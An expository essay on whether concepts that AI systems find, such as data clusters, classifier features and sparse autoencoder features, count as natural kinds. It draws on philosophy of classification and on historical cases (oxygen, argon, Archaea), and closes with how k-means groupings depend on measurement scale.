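# Judging whether concepts found by AI are natural kinds

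## Natural kinds, and the concepts that AI systems propose

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how things are and so supports reliable inference from some members to others. Gold is the standard example. A chemist who measures the density and melting point of one pure sample has in effect measured them for all gold, including gold still in the ground. Round green things also form a group, but it supports few such inferences. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls all belong to it, yet they have little in common besides their shape and color, so studying the apples wouldn't teach a botanist anything about the tennis balls.

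The idea of natural kinds goes back to nineteenth-century work on scientific classification by William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, and the term to the logician John Venn. The idea now has a practical use, because AI systems propose groupings faster than anyone can examine them. Algorithms divide patients into new subtypes and cells into new types, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks extract thousands or even millions of apparent concepts at a time. Some of these may mark real divisions, as gold does, while others are products of the algorithm or of the particular data it received. A cluster, feature or classification like these is a candidate until its status as a natural kind is decided.

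Khalidi, in *Natural Kinds* (2023), warns that the word "natural" misleads. Natural kinds contrast with arbitrary groupings, not with artificial or social ones, so kinds of money or psychiatric disorder can't be ruled out in advance. He also separates kinds, which belong to the world, from categories, which belong to language and theory. Nobody can compare a category directly with a kind, so the evidence for a match is always indirect. It consists of the category's success in helping people predict, explain and control things. Realists argue that this success would be a miracle if the category matched nothing. Anti-realists reply that a category can be useful without marking a division in nature, just as American and British butchers cut up the same cow along different lines.

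### Projectible categories and the grue problem

Gold, unlike round green things, is a projectible category, meaning that what people learn from observed members carries over to unobserved ones. Khalidi makes projectibility relative to a particular inference. Category P is projectible with respect to category Q if a person may legitimately reason from "this is a P" to "this is a Q". Someone who knows that a sample is beryllium can infer that it melts at 1560 K, as every other sample does, whereas someone who knows that a plant has pink flowers can infer only trivialities, such as that it has flowers. This matters for candidate kinds found by AI, since a grouping of patients might support inferences about one property, such as response to a drug, but not about another.

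The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the middle of the twentieth century that data alone can't determine which categories are projectible. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. Every observation that supports "all emeralds are green" therefore also supports "all emeralds are grue". But the first generalisation implies that emeralds dug up after t will be green, which is what everyone predicts, and the second implies that they will be blue.

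Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. He paired it with "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". Which word looks gerrymandered therefore depends on the language one starts from. Goodman fell back on entrenchment, the idea that people project "green" because they have a long record of projecting it. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that after seventy years no solution has won wide acceptance. He proposes judging the complexity of a theory's assumptions only in terms of quantities that people can measure directly, which would stop anyone from making a bad theory look simple by coining a word for it. Khalidi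 suspects that the riddle may have no satisfactory answer.

W. V. Quine responded in 1969 that evolution shaped human perception, so the similarities that strike people as obvious are ones that helped their ancestors predict things. That gives some reason to trust "green" over "grue". But Buckner (2020) observes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that Quine's argument does not show that categories which strike people as unnatural must fail to project. The argument also does not cover neural networks, which have no such ancestry and may sort things by similarities that no human would notice. A group that an algorithm finds in one hospital's records can result from that hospital's scanner, much as grue depends on a date, and the group would still fit those records perfectly.

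### What a candidate would have to be

Philosophers who accept that some categories project and others don't still disagree about why. Fifty reds in a row on a roulette wheel known to be fair give no reason to expect a fifty-first, whereas the properties of observed gold samples evidently do give reason to expect the same properties in new ones. The main accounts of natural kinds explain this difference in competing ways.

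In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the oldest answer, that natural kinds have essences. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, and concluded that the liquid would not be water. As Khalidi sets out this view, a kind has essential properties that all its members share and nothing else has. The members could not have lacked these properties, which are internal to them and part of their microscopic structure. Electrons fit well, because anything with the right mass, charge and spin is an electron and nothing else is. To count as a natural kind, a concept found by AI would need a defining property of this sort underlying the measurements that drew attention to it. Most scientific categories would fail this test. Biologists know of no genetic sequence that all members of a species share and nothing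 else has, and a group of patients without sharp boundaries could not qualify.

Richard Boyd's account, which he developed from the late 1980s, suits biology better. A property cluster is a set of properties that occur together more often than chance, though a member need not have all of them and no single property is required. Boyd added that a mechanism holds the cluster together. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, shared selection pressures and limits on how an organism can develop. A candidate would then need both the cluster and a causal process that keeps producing it. Most of the difficulties concern the causal process. Electrons have no internal mechanism that gives them their charge. Female and male animals look like good biological kinds, yet chromosomes determine an animal's sex in humans and temperature often does in reptiles. The philosopher Carl Craver raised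 a more basic worry, that Boyd's account needs a way to tell when two mechanisms are of the same kind, which is the question it was supposed to answer.

Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, drops the requirement for a mechanism but keeps the requirement for stability, which the mechanism was meant to provide. A mechanism does not guarantee stability, since a thermostat with bad wiring can fail to keep a room warm. Stability can also exist without a mechanism. Two fruit fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical although they do not interbreed, and Slater attributes this sort of resemblance to common ancestry and a lack of disturbance, not to any process that keeps restoring it. He instead requires what he calls cliquish stability. Suppose a kind has the properties P, Q, R, S and T. Finding P, Q and R in a thing must make it probable that S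 and T are there too, and the same must hold for many other subsets. These relations must also persist under the changes of circumstance that matter to the science in question. The requirement concerns which properties occur together, so a kind can meet it even if an individual member soon loses the whole set.

Khalidi's own account restores causation but does not require a mechanism. He describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or small sets of them, that bring about many others in a recurring pattern. Having atomic number 4 helps cause beryllium's melting point, rigidity and many other properties, though atomic weight and background conditions also contribute, and a single atom has no melting point. On this account, a candidate kind's core properties would have to cause its other properties, not merely accompany them. Kinds can have fuzzy borders and different mechanisms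 in different members, so the account can accommodate the two sexes. It fits the most fundamental particles less well, because their mass, charge and spin do not seem to derive from one another.

Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, object to setting one requirement for every science. Many microbiologists sort bacteria by genetic markers because the resulting groups are stable and easy to identify again, and do not much care whether the markers cause anything. Taxonomists who study the tree of life do not rely on overall similarity, since they will count a newly separated population as a new species even while its members remain almost indistinguishable from the old one. Ereshefsky and Reydon instead propose that a classification must achieve the aims for which people introduced it (the functionality condition), and must do so because of some aspect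 of the world and not merely because of human decisions (the grounding condition). "Canadian permanent resident" meets the functionality condition because it accurately describes who lives in Canada, but fails the grounding condition because the government decides by law who belongs.

This last account is the most permissive about what a kind can be, and it makes an awkward demand of AI-found candidates. Nobody has to state a scientific aim before running a clustering algorithm, and until somebody does, there is nothing for the classification to achieve. The others ask for progressively more evidence. Correlations of the sort Slater wants are what algorithms are good at finding, although even he requires them to survive a change of circumstances. Khalidi's causes and Boyd's mechanisms generally call for further work outside the original data, and essences for more still. A candidate can therefore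 pass on one account and fail on another with no dispute about the facts. (Whether several classifications of the same things can all be correct is a separate matter, known as pluralism.)

### Three sorts of candidate

The simplest candidates are clusters from unlabelled data. A cluster is a group of data points that an algorithm puts together by a chosen measure of similarity. The points might be patients, described by their laboratory results, or cells, described by the activity of their genes. Nobody tells the algorithm what groups to look for, so the groups it finds seem like discoveries. In the 1960s, a school of biology called phenetics similarly hoped to classify organisms without theory. Its members plotted organisms on graphs with one dimension for each trait and treated the densest clouds of points as species. Ereshefsky and Reydon explain that this failed because organisms resemble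 one another in indefinitely many respects, so someone has to choose the traits, and the choice depends on theory. Modern clustering has the same problem, because someone has to choose the measurements and the measure of similarity.

Trained classifiers supply another sort of candidate. People provide the labels (cat, dog, malignant, benign), but the features the network learns to use to tell the categories apart are new and can be very strange. In one well-known demonstration, a change invisible to humans led a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such invisible patterns carried real predictive information. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019, as Buckner reports, that networks trained only on images doctored in this way still did well on ordinary new ones. Researchers had first taken the errors as a sign that networks had memorised noise.

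Buckner argues that such patterns should not be sorted only into signal and noise, because there are also artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is informative, since it shows where the light was coming from, but it is partly a product of the lens and is not one of the objects in the scene. He also gives the example of birds whose eyes have an extra type of colour receptor. They can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people, and those contrasts may matter a great deal to a mate. So humans' inability to perceive a pattern is not evidence for or against its belonging to the things in the pictures. Successful prediction doesn't settle the question either, since lens flares can also be used to make predictions.

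The remaining candidates come from inside a network. They are called features, and they take more explaining.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes a word or an image, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each artificial neuron in the layer. These numbers define an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons' activations. Work on word representations in 2013 gave an early hint that directions could carry meaning. Researchers took the list of numbers for "king", subtracted the list for "man", added the list for "woman", and got a list close to the one for "queen". A similar shift worked for other pairs, such as "uncle" and "aunt", as if one direction stood for gender.

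Researchers would have preferred each neuron to stand for a single concept, since neurons are easy to inspect, but most neurons don't. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition works because any given sentence involves only a few of the things a model can represent. The drawback, as Grindrod (2026)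 explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, is interference, in which one active feature faintly activates others. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it as one.

If the hypothesis is right, the features are present but mixed together, and they have to be separated. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct the activations of one layer of a model as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, called its dictionary. The SAE passes the activations through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the layer they came from. Training penalises it for using many hidden units at once, because otherwise it could easily copy its input. Each hidden unit ends up with a direction, and the directions of the few units active on a given input add up to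 something close to the original activations.

Dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons and trained SAEs on eight billion samples of its activity, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. *DECODE* (2026) calls SAEs the most widely adopted method for decomposing language models and gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features. The largest dictionary in a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude had 34 million. The features come without names, so a person, or more often another language model, has to describe each one from the passages on which it is most active. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, accordingly distinguishes "features" from "concepts", which it ties to descriptions in ordinary language.

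Grindrod drew a random sample of features from five such dictionaries, each for a different layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. The features' descriptions include references to salt, references to roofs, terms about sports injuries, the keyword "namespace" in computer code, and aviation regulations. He also looked at which features in Bricken and colleagues' SAE are active on the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. Four features account for nearly all of the activity: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one that seems to concern first-person passages about time, and one for verbs that go with parts of the body. All four fit the word, but none looks much like a natural kind such as gold. The SAE's training doesn't select for features that do, since it rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features.

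### Kinds in the world and units in the model

Labelling a feature "salt" can suggest two claims, that salt is a kind of substance and that the model uses this feature. The first concerns a world-level kind, which is a natural kind among the things a model is about, such as a disease or a cell type. The second concerns a model-level unit, which is a component that the network uses in its computation, whether or not it matches anything in the world. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) raises the same distinction when it asks whether networks uncover the true factors behind their data or merely build useful features.

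Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, offers a workable standard for the claim about the model. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering that part removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions. His example of a model that passes is Newton's law of gravitation. The variable for mass is a working part of the law, since raising it raises the predicted pull, and massive objects are, on Khalidi's view, a plausible kind. The law is therefore a clear example of a model-level unit paired with a world-level kind. The label on the salt feature shows only that the feature is active in the right places. The feature would meet Freiesleben's standard if suppressing it also changed what the neural network predicts about salt.

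A kind in the world can also lack a matching unit in the network, and a unit can match no natural kind. Freiesleben cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The classifier needed a part that detected snow but none that detected wolves, so no unit matched the kind "wolf". The neuron for cat faces and car fronts, by contrast, is a real component whose output feeds into later layers, but no biologist or engineer will need a category that contains just those two things. Similarly, when a language model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can trace a feature for Texas that pushes the model towards "Austin". That feature affects the output, but it represents a state whose borders people settled by law and treaty.

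An SAE feature could help to reconstruct a model's activity even though the model makes no use of it and it corresponds to nothing in the world. Grindrod illustrates this with an analogy. Suppose every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be duplicates, and a person could rebuild a great many words from a fairly small set of them. But the strips depend on the font and where the cuts fall. They are not parts of what the words mean, and English speakers don't use them to say anything. Grindrod uses the analogy to argue that features which add up to the model's activity need not be the components it is made of. He accepts that it counts for something when the pieces are interpretable, as many SAE features are and paper strips are not.

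It is still unclear how often features are mere strips. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought the first view was favoured by the fact that similar features reappear in different models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that no general theorem shows recovered features to be a model's unique and complete set of internal concepts.

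Evidence that a concept plays a role inside a model is not evidence that it is a kind in the world, or the reverse. The 34-million-feature dictionary included a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and pushing Claude's activity far enough in that feature's direction made the model talk about nothing else and even identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can drive what the model writes, though somewhat artificial because steering usually takes a feature well above its normal level, but it is not evidence about bridges. Conversely, a new subtype of patients might predict who recovers, and so be a sound candidate for a world-level kind, even if no network has a part devoted to it. Negative findings need particular care. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, a search that finds no clean feature for a variable may have looked in the wrong layer, or used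 too small a dictionary or the wrong data, and the model may still be using the variable.

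## How scientists accepted and rejected new kinds before AI

Scientists argued about whether proposed kinds were real long before AI, and their arguments show what sort of evidence changes people's minds. Oxygen, argon and the Archaea (a group of microbes that look like bacteria) are all world-level kinds that did not fit the categories of their day, and competent people resisted each of them. Oxygen also had to displace phlogiston, a rival with a good deal of evidence behind it.

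### Oxygen and phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that everything combustible contained a substance called phlogiston, which burning released into the air. Many metals turn into a dull powder, now known to be an oxide, when heated in air. Chemists called the powder a calx and explained the change, calcination, as a loss of phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal restored the metal. Charcoal burns well, so they presumed it was rich in phlogiston and returned some to the calx. They thought that breathing released phlogiston too, and that a flame in a sealed jar went out because the air could absorb only so much of it. Phlogiston thus gave them a single explanation for combustion, calcination and respiration. The grouping was a good one, since modern chemistry also treats all three as reactions of one type, though it explains them by oxygen instead.

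In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and isolated a gas in which things burned unusually well. He concluded that it was ordinary air without its phlogiston, so it could absorb more phlogiston from a flame, and he called it dephlogisticated air. His method was hard to reconcile with the theory, because the calx turned back into mercury without charcoal or a similar source of phlogiston. By 1777 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance that combined with things as they burned. He named it oxygen.

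Priestley never accepted Lavoisier's account of oxygen, so it isn't obvious which of them discovered it. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler 2025) starts from the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that discovering a kind means finding out both that something is there and what it is. Kuhn would therefore date the discovery only to between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards. The philosopher Robert Hudson objects that a discoverer needs just enough understanding to pick the new thing out, even if that understanding is wrong, and he credits Priestley alone. Schindler replies that Priestley can't have isolated "dephlogisticated air", as he called the gas, since phlogiston does not exist. On Schindler's view, a discoverer must get some of the kind's essential properties right, enough to tell it apart from other things at the time. Lavoisier did this by treating oxygen as a chemical substance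 with its own mass. By this standard, an algorithm that returns an unexplained cluster of patients has done at most what Priestley did, which isn't enough for discovery.

Phlogiston's supporters knew the fact often used to explain its defeat, that the products of burning weigh more than the original fuel or metal. This is odd if burning only releases something, but many supporters replied that a metal absorbs something else as it loses phlogiston. Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist, suggested that it absorbs water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). Experiments then showed that the calx left by a burned metal gives off no fixed air unless it contains carbon as an impurity, and Kirwan abandoned phlogiston in 1791.

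The theory had also made a striking prediction. By 1783 Priestley thought that "inflammable air" (hydrogen) was phlogiston itself, so a calx heated in it should absorb it and turn back into metal. He heated lead calx in inflammable air with a large burning lens, and got lead. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (Chang, 2010) describes how Lavoisier explained this result without phlogiston. Henry Cavendish had just found that burning inflammable air produces water. Lavoisier argued that the gas in Priestley's experiment must have combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. Priestley had worked over a bath of water, so a little more would not have been noticeable. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, water appeared.

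Phlogiston theory could still explain even this. Cavendish, who supported the theory, proposed in 1784 that inflammable air was water with added phlogiston and that Priestley's gas was water deprived of it, so the two would make plain water when they combined. His version implied the same results as Lavoisier's, and he wrote that it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment which of these opinions is the truest".

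The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued in 1976 that chemists were nevertheless right to switch to the oxygen theory after 1783, because it kept making successful new predictions and the phlogiston theory stopped. Chang can't find these later predictions, or at least none that Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory didn't also make. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, and decided that water was a compound only after Cavendish's result. He also believed that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. He thought the heat of a fire was a fluid, caloric, that escaped from oxygen gas, which made it hard to explain how gunpowder burns without air. Chang lists two dozen chemists who held out, hedged or raised new objections, and some chemists used oxygen to account for weights while keeping phlogiston for what is now called energy. By Chang's account, chemists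 moved gradually towards oxygen, and no single experiment forced the change.

Philosophers also disagree about how completely the phlogiston theory failed. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, holds that the theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success of Science?*, replies that this defence relies on the modern theory of oxidation, which better explains the phlogiston theory's success. Either way, chemists had found a real and projectible pattern and attributed it to a substance that does not exist. Similarly, a cluster of patients could support good predictions because those patients really differ from others in some way, even if the disease named after the cluster does not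 exist.

### Argon

The discovery of argon began with a small discrepancy in measurements of nitrogen's density. In *Argon*, a public lecture from 1895, Lord Rayleigh described removing the oxygen from air first with ammonia and then, as a check, with hot copper. The second method gave a gas that was heavier by one part in a thousand. Rayleigh knew that about a seventh of the nitrogen from the first method came from the ammonia itself. He tried to enlarge the discrepancy rather than eliminate it, so he made nitrogen entirely from ammonia, and the gap grew about fivefold.

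Rayleigh then varied the source of the nitrogen. His glass globe held between 2.3100 and 2.3103 grams of nitrogen extracted from air by three methods, but only between 2.2985 and 2.3001 grams of nitrogen made from chemical compounds by five methods. The averages differed by about 11 milligrams, several times the spread within either set. The chemical nitrogen might have been too light because it contained hydrogen, or because some of its molecules had split into single atoms. Rayleigh took precautions against hydrogen. He also kept a sample for eight months, which should have given any single atoms time to recombine, and found its density unchanged. That left the possibility that nitrogen from the air contained something heavy.

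Cavendish had come close to finding argon in 1785. He passed sparks through air and extra oxygen until almost all the nitrogen had reacted, leaving a residue of about 1/120 of the nitrogen. Rayleigh repeated this with much more powerful equipment, while the chemist William Ramsay removed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium. Both methods left a gas with the same spectrum, the pattern of coloured lines by which chemists identify a glowing gas. To check whether their procedures were creating the gas, Rayleigh and Ramsay ran what was in effect a null control, treating nitrogen made from chemical compounds in the same way. They got only a small fraction of the usual amount, which Rayleigh attributed to argon dissolved in the water they used. He also partially separated the air without a chemical reaction, by drawing it through porous tobacco pipes, from which lighter gases leak faster.

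These results made it hard to deny that the gas existed, but not everyone agreed that it was an element. One suggestion was that it was N<sub>3</sub>, a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. Dmitri Mendeleev, the main creator of the periodic table, thought such a molecule would be exceptionally stable, though most of the chemists Rayleigh consulted expected it to be unstable or explosive. N<sub>3</sub> would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, but Ramsay's measurements were all below 20. Contamination with ordinary nitrogen could explain the difference only if it made up 14% of the sample, but the spectroscope could easily detect 2%.

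A further measurement was evidence against N<sub>3</sub> but created a new problem. Ramsay used the speed of sound in argon to work out the ratio between the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure and at constant volume, which was 1.65. Gases with two atoms per molecule, such as nitrogen and oxygen, have a ratio of about 1.4, while gases made of single atoms have the theoretical maximum of 1.67. Argon therefore seemed to consist of single atoms, with an atomic weight of about 40. That weight would place it just after potassium, at 39.1, among highly reactive metals, but argon reacted with almost nothing. The periodic table had no column for such an element.

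Finding other gases like argon solved most of the problem. In 1895 Ramsay obtained helium from uranium minerals and found that it too was inert and made of single atoms, with an atomic weight of 4. In *An Undiscovered Gas*, an 1897 address, he argued that the two gases belonged to a new group with a missing member. In several other groups, the first three atomic weights went up by about 16 and then by about 20, so he expected an inert gas with an atomic weight of about 20. He and his assistant Morris Travers had already looked for it in nearly every mineral they could get, and in gas from springs in the Pyrenees. They found it in the air in 1898 and called it neon, and they found krypton and xenon the same year. According to WHYY's *A Nobel Prize for noble gases*, Mendeleev changed his mind after Ramsay found more gases that were inert like argon.

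The prediction was better than the reasoning behind it. According to notes in a modern edition of Ramsay's address, he compared elements such as fluorine and manganese, which chemists no longer regard as close relatives. He also couldn't explain why argon was heavier than potassium, and could only point to tellurium and iodine, another pair whose atomic weights were in the wrong order. Nobody could explain the order until physicists understood the structure of the atom. Chemists had accepted argon well before then, based on a partial account that it was an element, consisted of single atoms, and belonged to a family.

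### Archaea

In the 1970s most biologists divided all life into eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, and prokaryotes, whose cells do not. Carl Woese and George Fox looked for deeper family relationships by comparing ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery cells use to make proteins. In *Phylogenetic structure of the prokaryotic domain* (1977), they explained that they chose this molecule because every self-replicating organism has it, researchers can isolate it easily, and it changes so slowly that it remains similar even in very distant relatives.

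An enzyme cut each organism's RNA into short fragments. The researchers separated the fragments and worked out the sequence of each, which gave them a catalogue for every organism. They then scored each pair of organisms, A and B, with the formula

S<sub>AB</sub> = 2N<sub>AB</sub> / (N<sub>A</sub> + N<sub>B</sub>)

Here N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub> are the total numbers of RNA letters in each catalogue, and N<sub>AB</sub> is the number in shared fragments, counting only fragments at least six letters long. The score ranges from 0 for catalogues with nothing in common to 1 for identical catalogues. If each catalogue had 500 letters and the shared fragments accounted for 125, the score would be 0.25.

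The published table covers thirteen RNAs, which fall into three blocks:

| Pairs compared | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Eukaryotes with each other | 0.29–0.36 |
| Typical bacteria (and a chloroplast) with each other | 0.19–0.34 |
| Methane-producing microbes with each other | 0.24–0.51 |
| Any two from different groups | 0.05–0.14 |

The methane producers were classified as bacteria, but by this measure they were no closer to typical bacteria than to eukaryotes. Woese and Fox proposed that they were a third primary line of descent and named it the archaebacteria, now called the Archaea.

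They had some reason to trust the measure. *Most important paper ever in microbiology* (2010), a retrospective blog post, describes how Woese's group had already been using such fragments for years to work out how microbes were related. The table also contains a check on the measure, a chloroplast from duckweed. Chloroplasts are the parts of plant cells that capture light, and many biologists thought they descended from bacteria that had come to live inside other cells. The duckweed chloroplast scored only 0.11 against the RNA from the main body of the duckweed cell, but 0.31 against a blue-green bacterium, its highest score with anything.

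Woese and Fox also cited traits that had not entered into the similarity scores. The methane producers' cell walls lacked peptidoglycan, a standard component of bacterial walls. The organisms made methane with coenzymes (small helper molecules) that seemed to be unique to them. Their transfer RNA, a different type of RNA from the one used for the scores, had distinctive chemical modifications at a point where bacteria and eukaryotes shared a common sequence. Woese and Fox conceded that the list was short, but said it included most of what anyone knew about these organisms. They also suggested that some salt-loving microbes whose walls lacked peptidoglycan might deserve the same rank as the three groups. Those microbes turned out to be archaea rather than a fourth group.

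Woese and Fox's proposal was controversial for years, and Nair (2012) credits it with helping to reclassify cellular life into three domains. In 1996 researchers published the first complete genome of an archaeon, a methane producer. Many of its genes for copying and reading DNA resembled those of eukaryotes more than those of bacteria, which would be very strange in an ordinary bacterium. Biologists still disagree about the group's rank. Some now think eukaryotes arose from within the Archaea, which would leave only two primary lines. Woese and Fox had warned that their scores could not establish the order in which the lines branched.

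Woese and Fox's group is the closest precedent for a kind proposed by clustering. It emerged from a table of pairwise similarities, and nobody had defined it in advance. But unlike the pheneticists of the 1960s, Woese and Fox had a theory of why their measure should track kinship. The scores alone were only suggestive, because the table covered just thirteen RNAs, the gap between the groups ran from 0.14 to 0.19, and the paper didn't report how high unrelated RNAs would score by chance. Most of the later confidence in the group came from traits that had not been used to form it.

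### What physics prizes reward

Three well-known cases could easily be unrepresentative. Schindler tested Kuhn's idea on a larger set, the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024. He calls a discovery "that-what" if scientists observe something surprising and only then work out what it is, as with oxygen. A discovery is "what-that" if scientists describe the thing in theory before they observe it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, almost fifty years after predicting it. By these definitions, argon was a that-what discovery and neon was a what-that discovery.

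He worked from the short official citations that say what each prize is for. The 53 prizes had 71 citations, since 18 prizes had two each. He classed 33 citations as discoveries of natural kinds or of their properties and set aside the rest, of which 27 were for instruments, 10 for general theory and one for modelling. For each of the 33, he recorded when scientists first observed the phenomenon and when they first understood it. He then read the Nobel Foundation's press releases and background documents and coded by hand whether they described the discovery as surprising, expected or revolutionary.

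The documents described all nineteen that-what discoveries as surprising and thirteen of the fourteen what-that discoveries as expected. A second coder checked these descriptions, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (the measure corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders agree perfectly). That figure doesn't cover the sorting into the two types, which sometimes took judgement. For example, Schindler counted the cosmic microwave background as a that-what discovery because, although a theory that could explain it already existed, the theory had not guided the people who found it.

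Only one of the 33, the 1986 discovery of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, won a prize before anybody had a correct account of it. It won in 1987, and the explanation offered at the time is now widely regarded as not fully adequate. In the that-what cases the correct account usually came quickly, with a median delay of one year, although ordinary superconductivity took 46 years. Acceptance could take longer. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz reported a planet the size of Jupiter around the star 51 Pegasi, far too close to the star for existing theories. Many astronomers suspected that pulsations or spots on the star had produced the signal, and accepted the planet only after theorists argued that it had formed much further out and moved inwards.

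The study is good evidence about what the Nobel Committee rewards, but weaker evidence about what makes a kind real. A sample of celebrated successes contains no failures, so it can't show how often a phenomenon with a convincing explanation turns out not to exist. It could not have included N-rays, for example, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists reported in 1903. The committee also seems to wait for an explanation before it awards a prize, which would exclude real kinds that nobody yet understands. For the same reason, the one-year median is a poor guide to how soon anyone will understand a typical cluster or feature. Schindler notes that he looked only at physics and that less famous discoveries may have to meet lower standards.

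### Six tests, and how phlogiston did on them

In these cases, the same few types of evidence changed scientists' minds, and each can be used to test candidate kinds that AI systems propose. Phlogiston passed most of these tests but was still rejected, so passing one test is weak evidence by itself.

| Test | What passing means | Example | Phlogiston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls against artefact | The candidate does not appear when researchers apply the same procedure to material that should lack it | Chemical nitrogen yielded hardly any argon | Failed: mercury calx became metal again with nothing to supply phlogiston |
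| Recurrence | The candidate reappears with new samples and methods | Sparks and hot magnesium left gases with the same spectrum | Passed: charcoal, oil and inflammable air could all restore metals |
| Prediction | The candidate implies something that nobody used in proposing it, and this proves true | Ramsay's missing gas turned out to be neon | Passed: inflammable air turned lead calx into lead |
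| Intervention | Adding, removing or changing the candidate has the expected effect | Hot metal took oxygen out of steam and left hydrogen | Apparently passed, in the same experiment on lead |
| A correct account | Someone can say, at least roughly, what the candidate is | Argon is an element made of single atoms | Failed |
| Unification | One idea explains facts that seemed unrelated | Argon and helium became members of one family | Passed: combustion, calcination and respiration |

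The same tests can apply to a unit within a model, such as a feature, but the evidence has to come from a different source. Researchers intervene on a feature by changing the network's activity instead of treating patients, as they would for a disease.

Phlogiston's two failures were less decisive at the time than they look in the table. A defender could suppose that phlogiston had entered the mercury calx along with the heat. Nobody could be sure that the phlogiston account was wrong until there was a better one, and Lavoisier's had serious errors of its own. The apparent success with intervention is more worrying for anyone who tests candidates found by AI, because it shows that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even when the experimenter is wrong about what was changed. Priestley did restore the lead by adding something, but he added hydrogen, which worked by removing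 oxygen.

Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, counts a category as a natural kind for a field if scientists in that field can't succeed without it, where success includes both accurate prediction and explanation. Phlogiston helped chemists do both for decades, but it fails this standard because they later succeeded without it. Nobody could have shown that chemists didn't need phlogiston before there was a rival to compare it with.

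## Groups and features that algorithms find where no kind exists

Clustering algorithms such as k-means return groups whether or not the data contain any, and a sparse autoencoder fills its dictionary even when it is trained on a network that has learned nothing. Rayleigh's apparatus, by contrast, could yield no argon, and it yielded almost none from chemical nitrogen.

### How k-means divides data

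A user gives k-means a set of points, a way to measure distance and a number of groups, k. The distance is normally the straight-line distance on a graph with one axis for each measurement. The algorithm looks for the k groups with the smallest within-group sum of squares, W. To get W, it takes the distance from each point to the mean of its group, squares it, and adds up the squares:

W = Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>x in group j</sub> ‖x − m<sub>j</sub>‖²

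Here m<sub>j</sub> is the mean of group j. Even a few dozen points can be divided in too many ways to check them all, so the usual procedure takes a short cut:

1. Place k centres, often on k randomly chosen points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The output is a group label for every point, along with the k centres.

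Suppose the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high, and k is 2. Splitting the points into left and right pairs puts each point 1.5 units from its group's mean, so W is 4 × 1.5² = 9. Splitting them into top and bottom pairs puts each point 2 units from its group's mean, so W is 16. The left–right split is therefore the best one. But if someone records the width in a unit twice as large, it measures 2, and W for the top–bottom split falls to 4. W for the left–right split is still 9, so the top–bottom split is now the best one.

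| Split | W when the sides are 4 and 3 | W when the sides are 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left pair and right pair | 9 | 9 |
| Top pair and bottom pair | 16 | 4 |
| Diagonal pairs | 25 | 13 |
| One corner and the other three | 16.7 | 8.7 |

The four objects themselves have not changed. Analysts often try to avoid this problem by rescaling every measurement to have the same spread, but that turns the rectangle into a square and makes the two best splits equally good. Rescaling is also a choice, because it gives a trivial measurement as much weight as an important one.

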